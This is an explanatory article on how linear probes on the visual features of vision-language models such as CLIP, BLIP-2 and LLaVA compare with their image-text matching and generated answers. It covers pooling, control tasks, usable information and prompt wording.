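# Linear probing of visual features compared with image-text matching and generated answers in vision-language models

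## Three kinds of vision-language model and two ways to measure them

A vision-language model is a neural network, or several joined together, that relates images to text. Some of these models pick the caption that best fits a picture, and others write an answer to a question about it. Both kinds first use an image encoder to turn the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), called visual features, and do all later processing of the picture from those features. Researchers can therefore train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property of the picture directly from the visual features, or they can score the model's response, which is the caption it picks or the text it generates.

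The two scores can differ widely. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, on pictures containing one to four objects. A probe on CLIP's features gave the right count for 93.5% of the pictures, compared with 49.0% for CLIP's own caption matching and 25% for guessing. The meaning of such a difference depends on what comes between the features and the response, which varies by kind of model.

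### How an encoder turns a picture into vectors

The seven models that Chandhok and colleagues compared all use a vision transformer as their image encoder. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from the transformer, a network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The vision transformer turns an image into a sequence by cutting it into square patches of P × P pixels, so an image H pixels high and W pixels wide yields N = HW/P² patches. It lists the pixel values of each patch and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, called the patch embedding. An embedding is a vector that represents something, such as a patch, a word or a whole picture, in a form a network can compute with. The encoder then adds a learned vector for each patch's place in the sequence, because later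 layers would otherwise have no information about where the patch was in the image.

The CLIP encoder in the counting test divides each 336 × 336 pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, and the encoder represents it with 1,024 numbers.

The encoder places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patches. This token corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every picture. The whole sequence then passes through a series of layers, 24 in an encoder of this size. Within each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and a small two-layer network then transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, the class token contains information from across the picture, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues use its final state to represent the whole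 image. The encoder also outputs the patch vectors, which now combine information about their own patches with information from the rest of the scene.

The encoder thus outputs 577 vectors, while a simple classifier or a similarity score needs one. Pooling reduces them to one vector, which can be done by taking the class token, averaging the vectors, or weighting them with a learned attention layer. The two scores in the counting test use different pooling methods. CLIP's matching starts from the class token, whereas Chandhok and colleagues trained their probes on an average of the encoder's output.

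### Cosine similarity, frozen models and zero-shot use

To compare two embeddings, most of these models use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1 although the second is twice as long. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0.

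A model is frozen when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Probing requires a frozen encoder, because if training the probe also changed the encoder, the probe would measure what the encoder can learn rather than what its features already contain. Developers also use freezing to build models, by training new components around an existing image encoder that they leave unchanged.

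Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task without training it on labelled examples from that task. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and reported 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *CoCa* that a zero-shot model may well have seen relevant labelled material during its original training, since labelled examples are excluded only when the model is applied to the test.

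A probe, by contrast, is trained on labelled pictures from the same task it is then tested on. The 93.5% and the 49.0% therefore differ both in where in the model researchers took the measurement and in how much task-specific training it involved.

### CLIP: two encoders and a shared space

CLIP, the contrastive model in this comparison, has an image encoder and a text encoder that process their inputs separately. The image encoder produces a feature vector f for the picture. The text encoder, a transformer, produces a feature vector g for the caption, taken from its output at a marker at the caption's end. The two vectors are not directly comparable, so CLIP multiplies each by its own learned matrix, W_i for images and W_t for text, to map both into a shared space. The similarity of picture and caption is then cos(W_i f, W_t g).

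Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both encoders together in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity of each matching pair and lowered that of the mismatched pairs in the same batch. As a result, a photograph of a dog ends up closer in the shared space to "a photo of a dog" than to a caption about something else.

To get an answer from CLIP, a researcher writes one caption for every possible answer. For counting, Chandhok and colleagues used captions such as "There is one cat" and "There are two cats". CLIP encodes the picture and all the captions, and its answer is the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the picture. CLIP doesn't generate text, so it can only choose from the captions it is given.

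A probe can use the image features from before or after they are multiplied by the matrix W_i. Radford and colleagues trained theirs on f, the features before multiplication. The model's response is computed after that multiplication and after the comparison with the text vectors. A wrong response can therefore originate in the image encoder, the matrix or the text encoder, and a probe on f bypasses the matrix and the text encoder.

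In their course slides *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, Xia and Liu (2026) explain that CLIP's successors, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, still use its two encoders and shared space but change how training scores the pairs. They also describe using SigLIP 2 as a frozen encoder that supplies image features to a language model.

### ALBEF and CoCa: matching plus a second component

Hybrid models have a matching path like CLIP's and a second component that processes the image and text together. The 2025 comparison includes two such models, whose second components differ.

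*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents ALBEF, which adds a fusion encoder to the image and text encoders. ALBEF can score an image-text pair as CLIP does, by comparing two vectors computed separately. A linear map reduces the class token from each encoder to 256 numbers, and the similarity of the two resulting vectors is the score. ALBEF can also process the text together with the image by passing the full sequences of text and image-patch vectors to the fusion encoder. In each of the fusion encoder's six layers, the text vectors take information from the image vectors, an operation called cross-attention. A classifier then outputs the probability that the image and text belong together.

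CoCa adds a text decoder, which writes text token by token. Yu and colleagues split it in half. The lower layers process only text and produce the caption vector for matching. The upper layers receive image features by cross-attention and predict the next word of a caption. A learned attention layer pools the image encoder's output into a single vector for matching, and another pools it into 256 vectors for captioning. Early experiments suggested that one vector suits recognition of the whole image, while tasks about particular regions need more.

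A hybrid model can therefore be scored on more than one kind of response. Chandhok and colleagues used cosine matching for both ALBEF and CoCa, which does not use ALBEF's fusion encoder or CoCa's captioning layers. Their reason is that neither model has a language decoder, but this is wrong for CoCa, whose upper layers are a language decoder. Their main text lists ALBEF with the contrastive models and CoCa with the encoder-decoder models, while their appendix calls CoCa a hybrid. For measurement, the grouping matters less than which response is scored, and under cosine matching both models behave like CLIP.

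A probe can be trained on the image encoder's output or on the pooled image vector used for matching. It can also be trained on vectors inside the fusion encoder or the captioning layers, but those vectors depend on the text as well as the image, so the probe no longer tests visual features alone.

### BLIP-2 and LLaVA: image features as input to a language model

Recent encoder-decoder models pass image features to a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. The language model takes a sequence of word embeddings as input, so a projection layer converts the image features into vectors of the same length. The model then places these vectors in the sequence with the embeddings of the question's words.

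LLaVA has the simplest design, in which one matrix W connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model named Vicuna (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*). If Z is the encoder's grid of patch vectors, the language model receives H = W · Z. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout training, which had two stages. The first adjusted only W, using pictures with captions. The second adjusted both W and the language model, using questions and answers about pictures.

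*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, the version in the 2025 comparison, which replaced the projection matrix with a two-layer network and moved to CLIP's encoder for 336-pixel images. The language model receives the picture as 576 vectors, one for each patch (*Imp*, 2024). These vectors come from the encoder's next-to-last layer, and the network lengthens each from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 (*OnceSelect*, 2026). LLaVA-1.5 shares CLIP's image encoder but does not use its matrix W_i, its text encoder or its single pooled vector, so a fault in any of those three cannot explain a LLaVA error.

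BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts a much narrower bottleneck between the image encoder and the language model. Its projection layer consists of the Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors that extract information from the image features by cross-attention, and a linear layer that converts the resulting vectors to the language model's input size. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or 24,576 numbers in all. This is less than a tenth of the 263,168 numbers (257 vectors of 1,024) that a large CLIP encoder produces at the lower resolution of 224 pixels. Training pushes the queries to keep the information most relevant to the accompanying text. Only the projection layer is trained, while the image encoder and the language model stay frozen.

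Chandhok and colleagues probed this path in three places: the encoder's output, the projection layer's output and the language decoder's output vectors. To measure the response, they asked the model a multiple-choice question, such as "How many dogs are there in the image? Choices: 1,2,3,4", and used a program to match the generated text to the closest option. They did the same with InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NEXT, which follow the BLIP-2 and LLaVA designs and add more training on instructions.

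| Model | Kind | Path from image to response | Places for a probe on the image side | Response in the 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Contrastive | Encoder, matrix, comparison with caption vectors | Encoder output; projected image vector | Best-matching caption |
| ALBEF | Hybrid | As in CLIP; alternatively the fusion encoder | Encoder output; 256-number image vector | Best-matching caption |
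| CoCa | Hybrid | Encoder, attention pooling, comparison with caption vectors; alternatively the captioning layers | Encoder output; pooled image vector | Best-matching caption |
| BLIP-2 | Encoder-decoder | Encoder, Q-Former and linear layer, frozen language model | Encoder output; projection output | Generated text |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Encoder-decoder | Encoder, two-layer network, language model | Encoder output; projection output | Generated text |

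### Three explanations for a gap

The probe-response gap is the probe score minus the response score on the same task. For CLIP on counting, the gap is 44.5 points. A model may answer badly because of any of three conditions.

The encoder's output may lack the information. If an encoder produced the same vectors for three dogs as for four, no later component could tell the pictures apart. A probe at the encoder's output would then fail along with the response, and the gap between them would be small. But a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because a linear classifier on averaged vectors can miss a property that depends on how the patches relate to one another. A language decoder that receives all 576 patch vectors might still recover it.

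Alternatively, the information may be present in a form that the rest of the path cannot use. In CLIP, the number of objects might change f in a direction that W_i almost erases, or in one that does not line up with the difference between the vectors for "two cats" and "three cats". In LLaVA, the projection layer might encode the count in vectors that the language model never learned to connect with number words. A probe can succeed in both cases because it learns its own weights from labelled examples rather than using the model's.

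The remaining possibility is that the information is present and readable but the model does not use it. A language decoder might be able to extract the count but still base its answer on something else, such as which answers were common in its training text. This is a distinct possibility only for models that generate text. CLIP's cosine matching is one fixed calculation over the whole image vector, so information it cannot read hardly differs from information it does not use. A decoder with billions of weights can compute an answer in many ways, so it can leave information unused even when it is able to read it.

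Each condition calls for a different fix. If the information is absent, the model needs a better image encoder. If it is present but in an unreadable form, the connection between vision and language needs better training. If a decoder could use the information but does not, the likely cause is the decoder's training or the wording of the question. Given CLIP's 93.5%, missing information is unlikely to explain its counting errors, but the figure does not show why the matching fails.

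## What a linear probe on visual features measures

A linear probe has a single layer of trained weights. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes at many layers of several image classifiers to find out whether a given part of a network holds information about a given property. A probe score measures only how well a linear classifier predicts the property from that part's features after training on a particular set of labelled pictures.

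### From picture to score

For a feature vector x and K possible labels, the probe computes

p = softmax(Wx + b)

The matrix W has one row of weights per label and b has one constant per label, so Wx + b is a list of K scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives K probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p_y over the training pictures, where p_y is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

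Chandhok and colleagues' counting test used 21,600 training scenes and 2,160 test scenes. For CLIP, x is the average of the encoder's 1,024-number vectors. There are four possible counts, so W has 4 × 1,024 weights and b has 4 constants, and training sets these 4,100 numbers. Suppose the probe gives the counts one to four the scores 1, 3, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.09, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct count's probability, so it is 0.44 if the scene contains two objects and 1.44 if it contains three. After training, W and b stay fixed. The probe predicts the most probable count for each test scene, and its accuracy is the share of correct predictions. CLIP's accuracy was 93.5%, or about 2,020 of the 2,160 scenes.

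The probe must be tested on scenes it was not trained on. In their bird test, Chandhok and colleagues trained on only 500 pictures of 15 species. When there are fewer pictures than numbers in each vector, a linear classifier can almost always fit every training label, even randomly assigned ones. A perfect score on those 500 pictures would therefore not show that the features distinguish the species.

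### How pooling, layer, scaling and labels change the score

Alain and Bengio pooled features to keep their probes small. The early layers of Inception v3 output a few million numbers per picture, so the weights of a single probe would have filled several gigabytes without pooling. CLIP's 576 patch vectors pose the same problem, since they total 589,824 numbers per picture.

Averaging solves this problem but can remove the property the probe is meant to find. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) kept a SigLIP encoder frozen and changed only the pooling. Each synthetic scene contained one small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. The probe had to identify the target's colour and shape from six combinations. Its answer counted as correct only if it was also right about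 an edited scene in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. Random guessing would get both scenes right 2.8% of the time.

The probe's accuracy was 3.5% with averaged features, 93.5% with a learned attention layer, and 99.3% with an average of only the patches that contained the target. It failed on the averaged features even though it had a hidden layer, which made it more flexible than a linear probe. In scenes where the target appeared alone, every pooling method gave at least 99.6% accuracy.

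The failure follows from averaging. If an edit changes M of N patch vectors and leaves the rest almost the same, the average moves by only M/N of the typical change in those M patches. The target was 14 pixels wide, the same as a SigLIP patch, so it touched at most four of the 729 patches. Averaging therefore shrank its effect to about half a percent of the change in those patches, while the other objects still shifted the average from scene to scene.

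The effect is smaller for ordinary object recognition, but it can still change which encoder looks better. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares standard linear probes on ImageNet with probes that learn how to weight the patches:

| Encoder | Training method | Standard linear probe | With learned attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (base size) | Reconstructing hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
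| BYOL | Matching two views of one image | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| CAPI | Predicting hidden patches | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| CLIP | Matching images and captions | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | Mainly matching images and captions | 85.2% | 87.0% |

With learned pooling, MAE overtakes BYOL and CAPI overtakes CLIP. Learned pooling adds trainable weights, which could explain some of the gain. But adding an extra weight matrix to plain averaging raised MAE's score only from 66.7% to 68.0%, so most of its improvement must come from how the probe weights the patches.

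No pooling method is best for every encoder. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes a search over five pooling methods, combined with four learning rates, because the best choice was unknown. Chandhok and colleagues used average pooling for each of their seven models, so differences between the models' probe scores may partly reflect how well averaging suits each encoder.

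The choice of layer can matter even more. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network trained to classify images into the ImageNet categories. A probe on the input pixels had an error rate of 99%. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every block in between. However, these probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to output, and a property that training does not reward may be easier to extract from an earlier layer. LLaVA-1.5's language decoder receives features from the encoder's next-to-last layer, so a probe on the final layer would test vectors that the decoder never receives.

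Feature scaling has no effect if training minimises the loss alone. If a feature is multiplied by 100, the probe can divide its weight by 100 and produce the same output. But many recipes also penalise the sum of the squared weights, to keep the probe from fitting noise. A feature that varies by 0.01 then needs a weight 100 times as large as one that varies by 1 to have the same effect on the output. The penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as large, so the probe tends to make little use of the feature.

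To avoid this when probing states inside a language model, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They recompute both values from the training part of each data split, so the test examples don't affect them. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, instead rescales each picture's whole vector to length 1, which discards any information in the length.

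More labels let a probe find weaker patterns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes an earlier language experiment by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman. With the full training set, probes identified parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. The trained network did clearly better only when the probes had fewer labels. Probe scores from 21,600 counting scenes and from 500 bird pictures are therefore not directly comparable.

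### Information that features carry, and information a linear classifier can use

CLIP's 93.5% on counting might support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the features carry information about the count, that a linear classifier can extract it, or that the model uses it.

The claim that features carry information has an exact meaning in Claude Shannon's information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label Y, measured in bits. Four equally common counts have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty on average:

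I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

A probe gives a lower limit on how much information the features carry about the label Y. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, obtain one by subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from H(Y), the entropy of the label. Accuracy alone also gives a limit, through Fano's inequality. If a probe distinguishes four equally common counts with 93.5% accuracy, at most 0.45 bits of uncertainty about the count remain, so the features must carry at least 1.55 of the 2 bits needed to identify it.

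This is a weaker finding than it may seem, because the pixels carry the information too. An encoder computes its features from the pixels and nothing else, and processing data cannot add information about a label. This rule is the data processing inequality:

I(Y; features) ≤ I(Y; pixels)

Pimentel and colleagues applied the data processing inequality to BERT, a language model. If no two sentences give the same vectors, BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. The inequality also applies to images, so no probe can show that an encoder added information about the count. An encoder with random weights might preserve as much of that information as a trained one.

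To measure total information, Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on that information. They acknowledge that many researchers who prefer simple probes are interested in how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a definition. They restrict the reader of the data to a chosen family V of prediction rules. For linear probing, V contains every classifier of the form softmax(Wx + b). The uncertainty that remains is the lowest expected loss that any rule f in V can reach:

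H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label, and "inf" means the lowest value that the rules in V can reach or approach. Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction that ignores X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family it can be far lower. Suppose a feature vector has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is "same" when they match and "different" when they do not. The vector determines the label, so it carries 1 bit of information about it. But no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the best linear probe gives each label a probability of one half, and the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the linearly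 usable information becomes 1 bit.

Computation can therefore increase usable information even though it cannot increase Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message carries the same information as its plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. Likewise, the later layers of ResNet-50 cannot hold more information about the categories than the pixels do, so the falling probe error across the network shows that these layers make the categories easier to extract.

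*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for features in general: a vector that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information but little that a linear classifier can use.

The right family of probes depends on which component of the vision-language model uses the features. CLIP chooses among a fixed set of captions with a linear calculation on its image vector, so linearly usable information is a natural measure for it. A language decoder is nonlinear, so a broader family is more suitable.

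Causal tests, which change the features or the picture and observe the answer, show more directly than probes whether the model uses the information. Zhang gives an example of the difference from six vision-language models, on 83 samples chosen because blurring the relevant part of the picture barely changed one model's output. Probes on the models' own encoders distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples.

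### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A high score could also come from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this ability. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, from 45 options, using the vector that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random part of speech. If "dog" received "verb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences was labelled a verb.

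Nothing about grammar helps with this task. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its vector and memorising the label. Because most test words also occur in the training sentences, what the probe memorises carries over to the test. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the second could have achieved much of its score by memorising words.

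Researchers who probe images often use a simpler control, shuffling the labels among the pictures. Chandhok and colleagues did this with LLaVA-NEXT, citing Hewitt and Liang as a precedent. With shuffled labels, probes on its visual features scored 23.8% on counting and 25.4% on spatial relations, where guessing gives 25%. On 15 dog breeds they scored 4.7%, against 6.7% for guessing. Chandhok and colleagues take these low scores as support for their probes.

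The shuffle cannot give that support, because it removes the part of the design that lets memorised labels carry over to the test. Each shuffled label belongs to one picture, and the test pictures are new, so a probe of any capacity is expected to score at chance even if it has memorised every training label. In the bird test, for example, a linear probe could fit all 500 shuffled training labels and still score at chance on the test. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their controls from tasks that randomise each example separately.

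Shuffling would also expose a mistake such as scoring the probe on its training pictures, and it shows what score a probe can get by favouring the most common label. Unequal class sizes may explain why the shuffled score on the Pascal VOC object test was 10.4% rather than 6.7%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning that inputs of the same type must get the same label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both a control task and a separate shuffled-label control. Its probes predict which of a language model's intermediate states will recover the correct answer when researchers transplant them, and states from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often. The control task gives every state at a given position the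 same random label, which tests whether a probe can recover the position. The shuffled-label control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe detects anything beyond position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control.

Both controls could be adapted to pictures if the type recurs and might predict the real label. For object recognition, the type could be the background. A researcher could assign one random object label to all beach scenes and another to all street scenes, then measure how well a probe learns them. Or the researcher could shuffle the real object labels among the beach scenes and, separately, among the street scenes. A probe that still beat guessing would be using the link between objects and backgrounds. For the counting test, the kind of object would be a poor choice of type if each count is as common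 for dogs as for cars. A probe could easily learn a random label for each kind, but recognising the kind would not help it count.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks even in language, because the best solution to one is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A control score depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the word can be identified from the features.

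### Untrained encoders and description length

Another control keeps the real labels and replaces the trained encoder with one whose weights are random. Alain and Bengio found that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a probe had an error of 8% on the pixels and about 2% on the layers of an untrained network. Random layers can thus make a property easier to extract, so a high score on a trained encoder does not by itself show that training was responsible.

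Hewitt and Liang also used an untrained network. A linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, because words were easier to memorise from the untrained features. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the features are equivalent controls in theory. In practice, they can still give different information about a particular probe, as the ELMo results show.

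Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also counts how hard the probe had to work. They imagine a sender who has the features and the labels, and a receiver who has only the features. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In the version that is easiest to apply, called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, the price of guessing among K options. Both sides then train the same probe on what the sender has transmitted so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block:

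L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, most blocks have short codes and the total code length is small. The score therefore reflects how many labels the probe needs.

Online code length can show which task is easier when accuracy is misleading. On the lowest layer of ELMo, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% on meaningless control labels, so the control task looked easier. But the online code needed 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the control labels. On the next layer, the accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%, and the code lengths were 96,000 and 515,000 bits. The same calculation would work for visual features, since it only requires retraining the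 probe on increasingly large parts of the training set.

### What high and low scores support

A high score on new pictures shows that, for pictures like those in the test, the features carry information that predicts the label and a linear classifier can learn to extract it from the given number of examples. The score does not show that the features represent the property itself, because the probe may rely on something that correlates with it. For example, pictures with more objects often have more of their area covered, so a probe could estimate the count from the covered area.

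Michalkiewicz and colleagues saw signs of such a substitute in their crowded scenes. When they increased the number of distractors that shared the target's shape but not its colour from one to three, the accuracy of the probe on averaged features rose by 28.4 points. Distractors with the other possible target shape lowered it by 24.9 points. The probe seems to have estimated how much of each shape the whole scene contained, which often gave the right answer without identifying the target.

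A probe can score low even when the features contain the information it tests for. In the 2025 comparison's spatial test, for example, LLaVA-1.5's answers were more accurate than the probe on its visual features. Pooling may dilute the information, as in the crowded scenes, or the features may encode it in a nonlinear form. It may also be easier to read from another layer. The probe itself may have too few labels or too strong a penalty on its weights. Before concluding that an encoder doesn't encode a property, a researcher would need to try other pooling methods, other layers and a more flexible probe. Failure in all of these would make that conclusion more likely but wouldn't prove it.

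## What image-text similarity matching measures

Similarity matching involves no training on the task, whereas a researcher who doubts a probe score can train another probe with more labels or on another layer. The matching score depends on the wording of the captions and on the text encoder, neither of which affects a probe on visual features.

### From captions to an answer

Oxford Pets, one of the 27 datasets on which Radford and colleagues tested CLIP, has photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog. For matching, the researcher writes one caption per breed, such as "A photo of a beagle, a type of pet." Let t_c be the caption vector for class c in the shared space, scaled to length 1. The captions are the same for every picture, so the program computes these 37 vectors only once.

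Let v be the picture's feature vector and P the matrix that maps it into the shared space (f and W_i in the description of CLIP above). CLIP's answer is the caption c whose embedding t_c has the highest cosine similarity with Pv.

Matching selects the caption with the highest similarity to the image, even if none of the captions describes it, and whether the gap to the next caption is 0.001 or 0.1. CLIP can also turn the similarities into probabilities by multiplying them by a learned constant and applying softmax. The constant affects how extreme the probabilities are but doesn't change their order.

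SigLIP 2 matches images and text the same way as CLIP but is trained differently. Its training treats every image-text pair in a batch as a separate yes-or-no classification, whereas CLIP's training scores each pair relative to others in the batch (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025). SigLIP 2 also gets its image vector from a learned attention layer instead of a class token.

### Prompt wording and prompt ensembles

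A prompt is the template into which a researcher inserts each class name. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a" before the class name, instead of the name alone, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. The captions in CLIP's training data were mostly phrases or sentences, so a single word is an unusual input for the text encoder. A single word can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and "boxer" is a dog breed in Oxford Pets but could also mean an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the prompt indicates that "boxer" means the dog.

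A prompt ensemble combines several wordings. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues used 80, including "A photo of a big" and "A photo of a small" followed by the class name. They averaged the text vectors of all the wordings for a class. With M wordings, the averaged vector gives the score

((1/M) Σ_m t_{c,m}) · Pv = (1/M) Σ_m (t_{c,m} · Pv)

Averaging the vectors is the same as averaging the scores, except that the program then rescales each averaged vector to length 1. The program stores one vector per class, so the ensemble takes no more computation per picture than a single prompt. The ensemble added 3.5 points to ImageNet accuracy, bringing the total gain from wording to almost 5 points.

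The change in captions raises the matching score by 5 points without changing the pictures, the image encoder, v or the probe score. Two studies that use different captions can therefore report different gaps between the probe and matching scores for the same model. The choice of wording can also reflect some information from labels. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets while developing it, which a strictly zero-shot test would not allow.

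### The same visual features with different text encoders

Replacing the text encoder can change the score far more than rewording the captions. In *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) paired the frozen image encoder DINOv2 with a series of frozen language models. For each pairing, they trained only a linear map from the language model's text vectors to the image vector space. They then tested matching on classes absent from the map's training data and averaged the accuracy over four datasets of animals, birds, aircraft and everyday objects.

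With class names as the text, accuracy was 14.2% for BERT-Large, an older language model, and 42.8% for Gemma-2, a more recent one. The image vectors were identical, so a linear probe on them would have scored the same for both. As a baseline, Ruthardt and colleagues replaced the text vectors with arbitrary, meaningless codes, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. More informative text, in the form of Wikipedia articles about the classes, raised BERT-Large's accuracy to 24.0% but Gemma-2's only to 44.5%.

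They also report that CLIP scored 1.4% on image classification with Chinese class names. CLIP's image encoder never receives the class names, so poor visual features cannot explain this score. A low matching score alone doesn't show whether the image encoder failed to separate the classes or the text encoder failed to represent their names.

### Matching as a linear classifier with fixed weights

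Each caption vector has length 1, so its cosine similarity with the picture is

cos(Pv, t_c) = (t_c · Pv) / ‖Pv‖

For a given picture, ‖Pv‖ is the same whichever caption the program compares it with. The winning caption is therefore the one with the highest t_c · Pv. This product can be rearranged as

t_c · Pv = (Pᵀt_c) · v

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side has the same form as a linear probe's score for a class, with Pᵀt_c as the row of weights and a constant, or bias, of zero. Radford and colleagues describe matching in these terms, as a logistic regression whose weights the text encoder generates.

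Chandhok and colleagues trained all the weights of their counting probe on labelled scenes. Image-text matching on the same task uses 4 × 1,024 weights, but P and the four captions determine all of them before CLIP processes any scene.

Class c beats class c′ when

(t_c − t_c′) · Pv > 0

so what matters is the difference between the two caption vectors. With two captions, matching depends on a single number, the extent of Pv along that difference. With K captions, K − 1 differences are enough to work out all the others. For example, t_3 − t_2 equals (t_3 − t_1) − (t_2 − t_1). Matching four counts therefore uses at most three directions of a shared space that has 768 dimensions in this CLIP model. If a change in the picture moves Pv at right angles to all three, the answer stays the same, however large the change.

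A linear probe for K classes also compares them along at most K − 1 directions, so having so few directions does not by itself put matching at a disadvantage. Matching is at a disadvantage because its directions are not fitted to the task. Training fits a probe's directions to separate the labelled classes, while the directions used in matching depend on how the text encoder represents phrases such as "two cats" and "three cats". The difference between those text representations may have little to do with how the image encoder represents two cats and three cats.

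Image-text matching also lacks a probe's bias term. Suppose the average picture's similarity to "two cats" is 0.05 higher than its similarity to "three cats", and the actual number of cats shifts this difference by only 0.02 in either direction. The difference then stays between 0.03 and 0.07, so matching always selects "two cats". A probe could use its bias to subtract 0.05 and answer correctly every time.

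Since matching is a linear classifier on v, it belongs to the set of classifiers from which a probe is selected. The most accurate classifier in that set must be at least as accurate as matching. The same reasoning covers a probe on the projected vector Pv, because any weights w applied to Pv amount to the weights Pᵀw applied to v. For accuracy on the same kind of pictures, this gives

matching ≤ best linear probe on Pv ≤ best linear probe on v

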